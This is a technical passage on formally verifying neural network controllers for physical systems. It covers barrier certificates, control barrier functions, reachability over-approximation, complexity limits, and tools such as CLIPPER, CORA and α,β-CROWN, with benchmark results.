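However, the calculation assumes that the controller acts continuously. Suppose it holds each action for 0.1 seconds. From x = 1 and y = 0, the car moves to x = 0.995 and y = −0.1, where x² + y² is 1.000025. This state is just outside the disc, so the disc is not invariant for the new closed loop, even though the car is moving back towards the centre. A different function works in both cases:

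h = 9 − 10x² − 4xy − 4y²

The barrier function is positive throughout the initial set and negative throughout the unsafe set. In continuous time, its rate of change is 4(x − y)², which is never negative. The function also meets the discrete-time condition for steps of 0.1 seconds.

### Control barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

Two related functions have similar conditions but lead to different conclusions. In the table, g(x, u) is the velocity of the state under control u.

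| | Barrier certificate | Control barrier function | Lyapunov function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Fixed | Any permitted control u | Fixed |
| Condition | ∇h · F(x) ≥ −αh throughout C | For each x in C, some u gives ∇h · g(x, u) ≥ −αh | V is zero at a target state, positive elsewhere, and falls along every trajectory |
| Conclusion | This closed loop stays in C | A suitable choice of controls keeps the plant in C | The state converges to the target |

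A learned controller may be unsafe even when a valid control barrier function exists, because it may choose a control that violates the function's inequality. Engineers can add a *safety filter*, which replaces the controller's choice with the nearest permitted control that satisfies the inequality. The guarantee then covers only the controller and filter together.

A Lyapunov function V can supply a barrier certificate. Since V only decreases, the set of states with V ≤ c is invariant for any number c, so h = c − V is a barrier certificate if this set contains I and avoids U. The reverse does not always hold. In the lane example, 1 − V is a valid barrier certificate for V = x² + y², but V fails the usual Lyapunov condition because its rate of change, −2y², is zero whenever the car has no sideways speed, even if it is off-centre.

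### Training a neural barrier

For complicated systems, researchers often train a second neural network to represent h. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, do this for control barrier functions. They draw sample states and adjust the network to reduce a loss that includes two averages:

- max(0, ε − h(x)) over the sampled initial states
- max(0, ε + h(x)) over the sampled unsafe states

Each average is zero only if h has the right sign by a margin, set by the small positive number ε. Another term penalises samples at which no permitted control satisfies the barrier inequality. A verifier then searches for a state that violates a condition and adds it to the samples, and training resumes.

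Even a loss of zero shows only that the conditions hold at the samples. If they fail anywhere on the boundary between samples, a trajectory may escape there. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) states that penalising violations at sampled states does not by itself produce a certificate. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 24 candidate networks in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* and found 7 invalid.

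Training can itself prove that the barrier conditions hold if the loss covers whole sets of states instead of samples. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) encloses all values that h and its rate of change can take on the relevant sets and computes the loss from these enclosures. If this loss reaches zero, the conditions hold at every state in those sets.

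### An exact check of a ReLU barrier

A network of rectified linear units divides the state space into pieces, and on each piece h is a linear function w · x + b. The boundary of C therefore consists of flat facets. Ren and colleagues proved that, in continuous time, C is invariant exactly when

w · F(x) ≥ 0

at every boundary state of every piece that contains a facet. An earlier exact method also examined every combination of pieces that meet at a corner, which can mean 2ⁿ − 1 combinations for n pieces. The new theorem makes this unnecessary.

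The algorithm has three stages:

1. Take one initial state and one unsafe state. Halve the line between them repeatedly to find a piece that the boundary crosses.
2. Follow the boundary into neighbouring pieces until no new ones appear.
3. In each piece, look for a boundary state at which w · F(x) is negative.

For a linear plant, the last stage is a linear program, which gives a definite answer. For a nonlinear plant, an optimiser first looks for a negative value, which would prove the candidate invalid. If it finds none, the solver dReal tries to prove that none exists. The initial and unsafe sets are each connected, so if one does not touch the boundary, testing a single state in it shows which side the whole set is on.

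The table gives the fastest and slowest runs for each of the four test systems. The layer sizes are for the barrier, not a controller.

| State variables | Hidden layers of the barrier | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 32 units | 4 s | Valid |
| 2 | 2 of 96 units | 13 min | Invalid |
| 3 | 1 of 32 units | 5 s | Valid |
| 3 | 2 of 96 units | 5.5 h | Valid |
| 4 (linear plant) | 2 of 8 units | 8 s | Valid |
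| 4 (linear plant) | 2 of 24 units | 6.3 h | Invalid |
| 6 | 2 of 8 units | 6 min | Valid |
| 6 | 2 of 12 units | 8.6 h | Invalid |

With six state variables, a barrier of only 24 units took most of a working day. SEEV reduces the work by adding a term to the training loss that favours fewer pieces along the boundary. In a spacecraft rendezvous problem with six state variables, the term cut the number of pieces from 6,371 to 627 without shrinking C, which covered 98.6 percent of the region outside the unsafe set. Verification took 10 seconds for one barrier in this problem and a minute for another. In a problem with three state variables, where an unmanned aircraft has to avoid a tree trunk, C covered 84 to 92 percent.

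These times are not directly comparable with those in the table because SEEV verifies control barrier functions, whereas Ren and colleagues check one fixed closed loop. With SEEV, a piece passes if at least one permitted control keeps the state inside.

### Checking a barrier with bounds

The verifier α,β-CROWN takes a box of inputs, but the barrier inequality has to hold only inside C, which usually has a curved boundary. Requiring it throughout a surrounding box would reject many valid certificates. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* therefore rewrites the condition so that states outside C pass automatically:

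h(x) < 0 or ∇h(x) · F(x) + αh(x) ≥ 0, for every x in the box

The verifier treats the calculation of the gradient ∇h as an extra part of the network, so it can bound the gradient with linear functions too. A box passes if the upper bound on h is negative or the lower bound on the other expression is positive. Otherwise, the verifier continues with branch-and-bound while also searching directly for a state that violates the condition.

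For a control barrier function, the verifier must also find the best control in each state. If the plant's velocity depends linearly on the control and the permitted controls form a polytope, the best control is always at a corner, so the verifier needs to check only the corners.

This approach needs a margin. In the lane example with the disc, both expressions are zero at x = 1 and y = 0. No box containing this state can pass, however small, although the calculation by hand accepts the state. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, saw a similar effect in their tests, where states with h or the barrier expression close to zero needed the most splitting.

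Their method uses the same kind of linear bounds but divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. It handled one barrier with two layers of 64 units in 1.7 seconds, while dReal took 635 seconds. A barrier with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units took 145 seconds, and dReal timed out on it. The slowest run took 36 minutes and examined 3.0 million simplices. All six barriers passed on 100 percent of the state space, but this figure does not measure the size of C, because states outside C also count as passing if h is correctly negative there.

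*Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) bounds the network, its gradient and the plant equations separately. This is simpler than bounding the whole expression, but the bounds are looser because the method doesn't account for how all three depend on the same state.

α,β-CROWN can also prove invariance without a barrier function. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, treat one control period of the closed loop as a single function and use the verifier to show that it maps a box into itself. An ordinary box rarely works. In the lane example, none does. At the right edge of the box, any state with positive y moves out, and at the left edge, any state with negative y does. Song and colleagues therefore train an invertible network that distorts the state space, so that a box in the new coordinates corresponds to a curved set in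 the old ones.

One method found invariant sets for all 45 test systems. A baseline found none, but it was adapted for the comparison from a method that normally trains the controller and certificate together. The successful method leaves the controller unchanged, so a regulator could use it on a manufacturer's controller. The set it finds must still contain the intended starting states and avoid unsafe states.

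### When no certificate turns up

A barrier check always starts from the same set C, so excess does not build up over time as it does in forward reachability, and a longer guarantee requires no more work. In the earlier example where each step halves x, the function h = x is enough to prove safety in one check, because half of a non-negative number is never negative.

But someone has to find a suitable function. Alavi and colleagues cite a standard theorem that a discrete-time system is safe if and only if a barrier certificate exists. To see that a safe system always has one, let h be 1 on every reachable state and −1 everywhere else. This function meets all three conditions, but writing it down requires the exact reachable set, and computing that set was the original difficulty.

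A search for a barrier certificate can fail even when the system is safe. The chosen family of functions may be too simple, training may have stopped at a poor candidate, or the verifier's bounds may be too loose. Even a genuine counterexample shows only that the candidate fails, and the system may still be safe. For example, the disc fails when the lane controller holds each action for 0.1 seconds, but the second function proves that the car is within its lane at every control instant.

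### How the function limits the certified region

The choice of function also determines how many starting states the proof covers. In the continuous-time lane example, a car at the centre of the lane stays in it for any sideways speed up to about 1.83 m/s. The disc covers speeds up to 1 m/s, and the second function, whose boundary is a tilted ellipse, covers speeds up to 1.5 m/s. By area, the disc contains 46 percent of the states from which the car stays in its lane, and the ellipse contains 69 percent. No other invariant ellipse centred on the origin contains more, so covering more states requires a more flexible function.

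Neural networks provide this flexibility, and Vertovec and colleagues note that larger networks can represent larger invariant sets. In their tests, networks with the smooth tanh activation gave the largest sets. But a larger network does not guarantee a larger set. In SEEV's tests with the tree trunk, doubling the width of each layer from 8 to 16 units reduced coverage from 89 to 84 percent with two layers, and from 92 to 88 percent with four.

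No certificate for a fixed controller can include a state from which that controller reaches U, and no control barrier function can extend beyond the largest keepable set. *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2023) trains a barrier to come close to this limit. The method draws more training data from parts of the state space where the verifier cannot confirm the conditions. For an inverted pendulum, the resulting set was larger than those from earlier neural barriers.

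For some systems, the search for a certificate can be limited to a restricted family of functions without missing any safe system. Alavi and colleagues study *monotone* systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. They also assume that raising a variable never makes an unsafe state safe, as with congestion on a road network. They proved that if such a system is safe, it has a certificate that changes in only one direction as the variables rise. The worst state in a box is then always its upper corner, so simulating one step from that corner is enough to check the whole box. This let them certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables, but the method requires monotonicity, which many controlled systems lack.

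### Flight geometry or training

A safeable region plays much the same role as a control barrier function. It describes states in which a suitable advisory exists, and a separate check must show that the network picks one. VerSAILLE's control envelopes work the same way.

The boundary of a safeable region comes from the geometry of flight rather than from training. Its formula covers a range of closing speeds and climb rates, and an engineer can explain why a particular state is outside the region.

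A trained barrier requires a model of the plant but no such formula, and it can be fitted to a particular controller. For VerticalCAS, C would need to contain only the starting states and every state that can follow from them, so, as with forward reachability, bad advisories in other states need not prevent a proof. But retraining the controller or changing the assumed pilot delay could invalidate the barrier.

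Some barrier conditions are also unsuitable for advisory systems. The theorem by Ren and colleagues assumes that the velocity F(x) changes continuously with the state, but a collision avoidance network can jump from one advisory to another. The discrete-time conditions allow such jumps. To use these conditions, a designer would have to add the current advisory and any earlier ones the pilot may still be following to the state, and separately bound the motion between decisions.

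## Why over-approximation can defeat a proof about a safe controller

Every method described so far can fail to prove a safe controller safe. Engineers call all these failures conservatism, but they have two causes, and finer computation removes only one.

### Excess and pessimism

*Pessimism* comes from the model itself, whereas excess, the unreachable part of a computed set, comes from the computation. In a pessimistic model, the unsafe state is reachable, but only through events that would hardly ever happen together, such as a pilot always responding at the least favourable limit.

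In principle, computing the reachable set exactly would show whether its overlap with the unsafe set is only a result of over-approximation. If the overlap remains, the collision is possible in the model, and only changing the model, the controller or the question can help.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* illustrates the pessimism of worst-case analysis with an agent that crosses slippery ground with a pit in the middle. Each move has a 70 percent chance of going in the chosen direction and a 10 percent chance of going in each of the other three. If the agent is five moves from the pit and heading elsewhere, the chance of five slips in a row towards the pit is 1 in 100,000. A worst-case analysis still cannot rule out a fall, even with smaller cells.

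The method in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* instead computes an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Rare events add little to this bound, but someone has to supply the probabilities, and multiplying them is valid only if the events are independent. A pilot who reacts slowly once may react slowly throughout an encounter, so the worst case can be much more likely than the product of the probabilities. The method also over-approximates, because when the possible next states touch several cells, it assigns the whole probability to the worst one.

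When a proof fails, it is often unclear whether the system can actually reach an unsafe state or the over-approximation only makes it seem so. Julian and Kochenderfer loosened the limits on the pilot's acceleration until their proof failed. The marked collision cells could have come from extreme but possible flying, from the grid's over-approximation, or from both.

### Where excess comes from

One source of over-approximation is the enclosure of activation functions. If the input of a rectified linear unit ranges from −w to w, the upper line of the enclosure is w/2 above the true output when the input is zero. Halving the range only halves this gap.

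The Chebyshev polynomials that Xie and Alanwar use can approximate smooth activations much better. The tool adds an interval that covers the polynomial's largest error, and the set remains a polynomial zonotope, so the rest of the computation does not change. The table shows the largest error for the sigmoid on inputs from −4 to 4, where the function varies by less than 1.

| Degree | Taylor polynomial | Chebyshev polynomial |
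|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.00000000006 |

The Taylor errors grow because the range extends beyond the sigmoid's nearest singularities, at a distance of π. Controllers sometimes use the function 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)) to switch smoothly between two modes. For a range centred at m, the distance to this function's nearest singularities is √(m² + π²τ²). This distance is smallest at the switching point, m = 0, so Taylor polynomials are least useful where the controller changes its decision. A smaller τ makes the switch sharper and reduces the distance further.

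The plant equations also need an enclosure. For example, a unicycle's position changes at a rate equal to its speed times the cosine of its heading. Akinwande and colleagues compared ways of bounding this product in their tool CLIPPER. Bounding the whole product took 12 seconds. Bounding its parts separately and combining the results took 88 seconds but gave a set with less than a third of the volume after 15 steps.

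Even when the plant equations are solved exactly, the shape of the computed set can make it include states the plant cannot reach. Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, discuss a plant in which x stays constant and y grows at the rate x². It starts with y = 0 and x between −1 and 1, so after one unit of time the reachable set is the curve y = x². Any convex set containing this curve also contains (0, 1), the midpoint between the curve's ends. Every point on the curve differs from this midpoint by more than 0.61 in at least one coordinate. A collection of small boxes can follow the curve more closely, but the number needed rises quickly as the required precision gets finer. Zhang and Yap's algorithm used 213 boxes for a precision of 0.3, 2,389 for 0.1 and 46,421 for 0.02.

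A tool also over-approximates when it doesn't track how the state and the action depend on each other. In the earlier one-variable example, the true range halves at every step, but the range computed from separate state and action ranges becomes 1.5 times as wide at every step. Akinwande and colleagues' default computation similarly loses such relations because it stores only a box after each step. If a check fails, CLIPPER can instead express later states in terms of the initial state and all the disturbances, which keeps the relations across time but takes more computation.

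Boxes around rotating sets cause the wrapping error described earlier. With each turn through an angle θ, the width of the box grows by the factor

|cos θ| + |sin θ|

For a turn of 45 degrees, this factor is √2, so a full circle makes the box (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide.

Shorter time steps make the loss worse. After a full circle, the box is about 200 times its original width with turns of 10 degrees, and about 480 times with turns of 1 degree. The remedy is to track the set's orientation. When Zhang and Yap did this for a square circling the origin, their algorithm needed 85 small boxes at each of nine moments during the circle. Without the orientation, it needed more and more boxes to stay equally close to the true square.

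The last source of over-approximation is the grid method, which rounds each region outward to whole cells. A region 12 ft long can touch three 10 ft cells, and the analysis then continues with all 30 ft.

### How excess grows from step to step

Suppose each step adds new excess e and multiplies the excess already present by a gain L. After k steps, the total is

e + eL + eL² + … + eL^(k−1) = e(L^k − 1) / (L − 1)

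If L is exactly 1, the total is ke. The table uses e = 0.01.

| Gain L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.0995 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

A *contracting* loop, in which nearby trajectories approach each other, is easier to verify because the excess from earlier steps shrinks as new excess is added. With L = 0.9, the total never exceeds e/(1 − L) = 0.1, however long the horizon, so a safety margin of 0.1 is enough. With L = 1.1, the total passes 1 after 26 steps. Halving e delays this by only about seven steps, because the excess doubles in that time.

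The relevant gain is that of the computation, which can exceed 1 even when the real loop contracts. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and moves it 10 percent closer to the origin. After a full circle of eight steps, the true set is 0.43 times its starting width. A box computed to enclose the set grows by a factor of 0.9 × √2 = 1.27 per step, so it ends up 6.9 times its starting width.

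*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) gives the general rule for repeated multiplication by a matrix A. The true iterates converge if every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below 1. But the widths of the computed intervals depend on |A|, the matrix of absolute values of A's entries. If |A| has an eigenvalue above 1, the intervals can diverge even when every true trajectory converges.

In nonlinear systems, the excess e can itself grow. A wider set gives the activation functions a wider range of inputs, which loosens their enclosures and widens the next set further. Xie and Alanwar observed this for the cart with a rotating weight when they made its initial set 82 times as wide as in the published benchmark. Over the first five steps, the results from Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials differed by a factor of at most 1.1. The factor was 1.7 after seven steps and 3.6 after nine. At the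 tenth step, the Taylor computation passed the limit at which the tool stops, while the Chebyshev computation finished all ten.

Better polynomials cannot prevent every such failure. In a loop with a smooth switch, sampled trajectories stayed within a width of 1 and converged to a point. But the computed sets still exploded with both kinds of polynomial at degree 8 and above, once the box was about 1 wide. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the new box that the tool computes after every step.

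### What each approach loses

The methods differ in where their excess comes from and in whether it builds up over time.

| Approach | Sources of excess | Builds up over time? | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reachable sets | Activations, plant equations, shape of the sets, lost dependence | Yes | Worst disturbance at every step |
| Cells on a grid | Rounding to cells, several advisories in one cell | Yes | Worst permitted acceleration every second |
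| Backward reachable sets | Same as for forward sets | Yes, backward from the unsafe set | Worst disturbance at every step |
| Safeable-region check | Straightened boundaries, states no encounter reaches, one follow-up advisory for all paths | No | Slowest closing speed, worst compliant pilot |
| Barrier certificate | Loose bounds, too simple a function | No | Worst permitted disturbance |

The safeable-region check does not accumulate over-approximation error across decisions, because it treats each one separately. But it fixes a single follow-up advisory in advance, whereas a real system detects the pilot's path before choosing one. The check can therefore reject states from which a real system could still avoid a collision. Finer arithmetic would not prevent these rejections, because they come from the formula.

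The assumption about closing speed is harder to classify. A slow encounter can give the VerticalCAS networks the same inputs as a fast one, so an advisory that fails only in slow encounters is still a real failure in the model. Counting that failure is pessimistic if such encounters are rare. If the aircraft can never close that slowly, the model includes impossible encounters, and a better bound on closing speed would exclude them.

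### Real and spurious counterexamples

When a computed set overlaps the unsafe set, an engineer can investigate as follows:

1. Find the initial states and disturbances that lead to the overlap in the computation.
2. Simulate the original controller and plant from some of these states. If a trajectory enters the unsafe set, the counterexample is real.
3. If none does, split the states into smaller groups or tighten the bounds, and compute again.
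4. If the overlap disappears, the counterexample was spurious. If it remains, return to step 1 with the smaller groups.

A simulation that ends safely does not show whether over-approximation caused a proof to fail, but refining the approximation can, as Xie and Alanwar showed for an oscillator over 100 steps. With Taylor polynomials, the computed set grew out of control at step 17 and their tool returned "unknown". With Chebyshev polynomials of the same degree, the tool proved that the oscillator stays within its limits and reaches its goal. Nothing else changed between the runs, so the Taylor proof failed only because of over-approximation.

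The simulation has to use the same model as the proof. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion in the ARCH-COMP benchmarks with discrete steps, then sampled trajectories and found that four of the 12 properties were false. Competing tools had proved the continuous versions of three of these properties, which concern the cart and the single pendulum. The counterexamples are valid for the discrete model, but they do not refute the proofs about the continuous one.

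Over a finite time, refinement can in principle make the over-approximation error arbitrarily small. Zhang and Yap give an algorithm for differential equations that always stops and whose boxes extend at most ε beyond the true set in each direction. It assumes that every permitted starting state has a unique solution over the whole period. The boxes prove safety if the true set is more than ε away from the unsafe set in some coordinate, but they cannot prove it for any positive ε if the two sets just touch.

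The computation can be enormous. For an initial box of width w, n state variables and a unit of time, the number of pieces is at most of the order of

(2w e^μ / ε)ⁿ

μ bounds the rate at which nearby trajectories separate and is negative if they approach each other, so a contracting system needs fewer pieces. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 2ⁿ, which is 16 for four variables and 4,096 for twelve.

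### Measured excess

Xie and Alanwar measured how much larger the computed sets were than the true ones. Softmax, in the first row, turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

| Test | Measure | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, degree 8 | Area | 3.6 times the true set | 1.3 times |
| A function with singularities near the real axis, degree 10 | Area | 460 billion times | 1.17 times |
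| Random networks with two to four tanh layers | Width | 1.7 to 2.1 times | 1.4 to 1.6 times |
| Cart with a rotating weight, start 82 times as wide, ten steps | Width | About 100 times | About 8 times |

For softmax, an enclosure with straight lines had 6.3 times the true area.

The large differences appear only under particular conditions. Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials gave results that agreed to eight significant digits on several standard benchmarks with their published initial sets. For polynomial plant equations, the results were identical because the method does not need to approximate anything. On the pendulum and two other families of test systems, Chebyshev polynomials allowed proofs from initial sets only 7 to 22 percent wider than those Taylor polynomials allowed. For the cart, the initial sets were 34 percent wider with the sigmoid controller and 67 percent wider with the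 tanh controller.

The quality of the baseline also affects such comparisons. In their first runs, Xie and Alanwar found a gain of 33 to 38 percent in closed loop. After they gave the Taylor method tighter error bounds, the gain fell to between 9 and 22 percent.

Akinwande and colleagues compared whole tools on the discrete versions of the 12 ARCH-COMP problems. CORA, which uses zonotopes, produced the smallest final set by volume on six of them, and CLIPPER, which uses boxes, did so on two. CORA was also faster on the unicycle and both navigation problems, where the vehicle's changing heading rotates the set. For the robust navigation controller, CORA took 7 seconds and CLIPPER took 106. But CORA reached no result on the airplane and attitude control problems, which have 12 and six state variables, while CLIPPER completed them in 15 and 4 seconds. Comparing the volumes ranks the tools but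 does not measure how far each computed set is from the true set.

### Limits on exact and fast methods

No known method is both exact and fast for every system. Even for a network alone, without the plant it controls, deciding whether some permitted input gives a forbidden output is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed input, but no known algorithm can always quickly find such an input or show that none exists. The Reluplex paper published this result in 2017. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

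These networks can have many inputs, whereas a controller may have only a few. For networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of units. Each unit divides the input space with a flat boundary, and the network is linear plus a constant in each resulting region. A hundred units can create up to 5,051 regions with two inputs, but up to about 1.2 quadrillion with twelve.

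Depth can make verification hard even with few inputs. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification is NP-complete for deep networks with four inputs and at most four units per layer. A closed loop in effect adds layers, because it applies the network again in each control period.

Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a controller is safe. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* for a plant whose next state is the controller's output. Their network simulates a simple computer with two counters, and its three inputs are the current program line and the two counts. In each control period, the network carries out one instruction, which adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. The unsafe set contains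 the states in which the program has stopped. A general safety verifier could therefore decide whether any such program ever stops, which is known to be impossible.

For this plant and many others, including ones that switch between linear equations, a program can search longer and longer horizons and eventually find any collision that exists. If another program could eventually prove every safe system safe, running the two side by side would decide whether any system is safe. No program can decide that for every system, so every sound method fails to prove some safe systems safe when the horizon is unlimited.

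The counters in this construction can grow without bound, but confining the state does not help. Bournez and colleagues keep all four state variables between 0 and 1 and store the computer's memory in their digits. The difficulty then depends on the horizon:

| Horizon | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A limit T, with running time measured against T | NP-complete |
| A limit T, with running time measured against the number of digits in T | NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists |
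| No limit | Undecidable |

The construction needs exact digits, which a real machine with noisy sensors could not preserve. Allowing a small tolerance in the answer makes some questions easier. Ivanov and colleagues showed that the outputs of deep sigmoid networks can be checked up to a tolerance, whereas their result for exact checking of these networks depends on Schanuel's conjecture. But checking with a tolerance may still be slow, because Bournez and colleagues proved that a tolerant version of the problem is NP-complete for networks with six units per layer and common smooth activations.

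These are worst-case results, so a particular controller may still be easy to verify. According to Bournez and colleagues, restricting the problem to narrow networks is not enough to make it tractable, and the remaining option is to restrict the dynamics or the network's parameters.

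## Tighter bounds, splitting, and controllers trained to be verifiable

When a verifier returns "undecided", an engineer can either tighten the analysis or change the controller. Tightening the analysis takes more computation, and it cannot prove safety if the controller is unsafe. Changing the controller may make it easier to verify, but may also make it perform worse.

### Splitting the initial set

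The simplest way to tighten the bounds is to split the initial set and verify each piece separately. In a smaller piece, fewer network units are undecided and the enclosures of the plant equations fit more closely. If every piece is verified safe, the whole initial set is safe.

The cost depends on how quickly excess grows. In the earlier one-variable example, each step halves x, and a tool that bounds the state and the action separately cannot prove that a start between 1 and 2 stays at zero or above. Splitting the start into equal pieces delays the failure:

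| Steps to prove safe | Pieces needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 121 |
| 10 | 29,524 |

Each further step roughly triples the number, because the true distance from zero halves while the width of the computed range grows by half.

With several state variables, the pieces multiply. Four pieces per variable make 16 boxes for two variables and nearly 17 million for twelve.

Splitting even two variables can take a long time if the verifier is slow. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) studied an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. They divided the starting distances and headings into 2,000 rectangles of 0.1 metres by 1 degree. The verifier, Verisig, took 233 seconds per rectangle on average, or about 130 hours on one processor core. It proved only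 141 rectangles safe. Simulation found failures in 896 others. For the remaining 963, Verisig produced no proof and simulation found no failure from 100 sampled starts in each.

Splitting the initial box only where it helps leaves fewer pieces to verify. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, mainly split along the variables that appear in the safety conditions, such as a drone's position and tilt. They also calculate how strongly the box's width in each direction affects the overlap with the unsafe set, and split along the direction with the largest effect.

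### Symbolic propagation

A tool can avoid much of this splitting with symbolic propagation, which expresses each later state in terms of the initial state and computes a range only at the end. In the one-variable example, the state after ten steps is x(0)/1024, which ranges from about 0.001 to 0.002, and the tool needs one piece instead of 29,524. Symbolic propagation also avoids the wrapping error. Eight turns of 45 degrees combine into one full turn, so the computation returns the original box.

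A nonlinear closed loop rarely has such a simple formula, so the tool keeps a linear bound on each side:

A x(0) + C d + b ≤ x(k) ≤ A′ x(0) + C′ d + b′

Here d lists all the disturbances up to step k. Both sides still contain x(0), so terms that come from it can cancel.

The straight lines that enclose a nonlinear term are valid only over a certain range, so this more precise method needs rough bounds on the state at each step beforehand. The calculation also includes a copy of the plant and the network for every step, so it takes more time and memory as the horizon grows.

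### CLIPPER: a cheap pass and a tighter one

CLIPPER, a tool by Akinwande and colleagues, starts with a quick pass that computes one box per time step, bounding each state variable separately. If the boxes avoid the unsafe set and the last requirement, reaching the goal, also holds, the proof is finished. If the check fails at some step, CLIPPER tightens the set at that step with a symbolic pass, which uses the boxes as ranges for its linear bounds.

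Network verifiers already have linear bounds for activation functions, but not for arbitrary plant equations with several interacting variables. CLIPPER constructs linear bounds for such equations from a grid. It bounds the function at the grid points, joins the points with flat pieces, and then looks for one plane above all the pieces and another below them. Any slope gives a valid bound, because the tool shifts each plane until it is above or below every grid point, so it can adjust the slopes freely to tighten the bounds.

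For x between 0 and 2, with grid points at 0, 1 and 2, a single upper line gives x² ≤ 2x, which is twice the true value at x = 1. If the tool splits the range at 1, it can use x² ≤ x on the left and x² ≤ 3x − 2 on the right, and both are exact at x = 1.

If the bounds are still too loose and CLIPPER has found no real counterexample, it begins branch-and-bound. It can split the initial set, the state at a later time step, or the input range of one network unit. It uses gradients to estimate how much each split would improve the bound, then makes the split with the largest estimated improvement. After splitting a later state, it recomputes the ranges for the rest of the horizon separately for each half.

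Splitting later states is worthwhile. With a budget of 96 pieces, it made the final sets 1.4 times smaller in volume for the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller for attitude control than splitting only the initial set did, but it took 15 to 25 percent longer.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on discrete-time versions of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. The table gives the time in seconds for the eight properties that appear to be true. A dash means the tool found no proof, and "n/a" means it does not support the problem. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify are older tools that turn the plant and controller into mixed-integer programs.

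| Benchmark | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – | 12.0 | 111 |
| Cart staying in a box | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562 | 984 |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | n/a | n/a |
| Navigation, standard controller | 865 | 265 | – | – | n/a | n/a |
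| Navigation, robust controller | 106 | 7.4 | – | – | n/a | n/a |
| Quadrotor | – | – | – | – | n/a | n/a |
| Spacecraft docking | – | – | – | – | n/a | n/a |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties and CORA proved five. This ranking may not hold in continuous time, where CORA did prove the quadrotor property and CROWN-Reach proved the cruise control property. Akinwande and colleagues also had to modify CROWN-Reach and immrax for the discrete-time comparison.

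Although the two navigation controllers have the same number of layers and units and steer the same vehicle, CLIPPER took an eighth as long on the robust one as on the other, and CORA took about a thirty-sixth as long. The choice of controller can therefore affect running time as much as the choice of tool.

### Training with the verifier in the loop

Engineers usually train a controller first, verify it afterwards and start again if the proof fails. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, proposed to run the verifier after every change to the controller, which they call "design-while-verify". They measure the distance from the computed reachable set to the unsafe set and count any overlap as a negative distance. To find out how to change the parameters θ, they shift them slightly by p in both directions, compute the reachable set each time, and estimate the slope:

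(distance for θ + p − distance for θ − p) / 2p

They do the same for the goal, then adjust the parameters and repeat.

For a cruise control system with a linear controller, this took about 60 updates. *Reinforcement learning* trains a controller by trial and error to earn a reward. DDPG, a standard form of it, took about 13,600 iterations. The resulting small neural network was safe in 99.8 percent of simulations, but its computed reachable set grew extremely large after about ten steps.

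Each update is slow, however. For an oscillator controlled by a network with just two hidden units, Wang and colleagues needed about 55 updates of 86 seconds each. With tighter verifier settings they needed about 40, but each took 115 seconds, so the total time hardly changed.

Wu and colleagues do not need the trial shifts, because the verifier α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with differentiable operations. One backward pass gives the slope for every controller parameter. Their plant model is a small ReLU network, so the verifier can treat plant and controller as one deep network.

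The training follows a *curriculum*, a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty. It starts from a controller that an ordinary method has already trained and extends the horizon one step at a time. In phase k, the verifier bounds the state after k steps from each cell of the initial set. If a computed range from l to u overlaps an obstacle between a and b, the training loss includes the penalty

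max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0)

For an obstacle between 4 and 5 metres and a computed range of 3 to 4.5 metres, the penalty is 0.5 × 2 = 1. It falls to zero once the upper end of the range drops to 4 metres. The penalty is the same whether the real vehicle comes too close or the computed range is too wide, so training can reduce it by making the vehicle safer or making the controller easier to bound.

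Changing the controller to make step 30 safe can make step 12 unsafe. Wu and colleagues therefore store the cells that came close to the unsafe set in earlier training phases and keep them in the loss.

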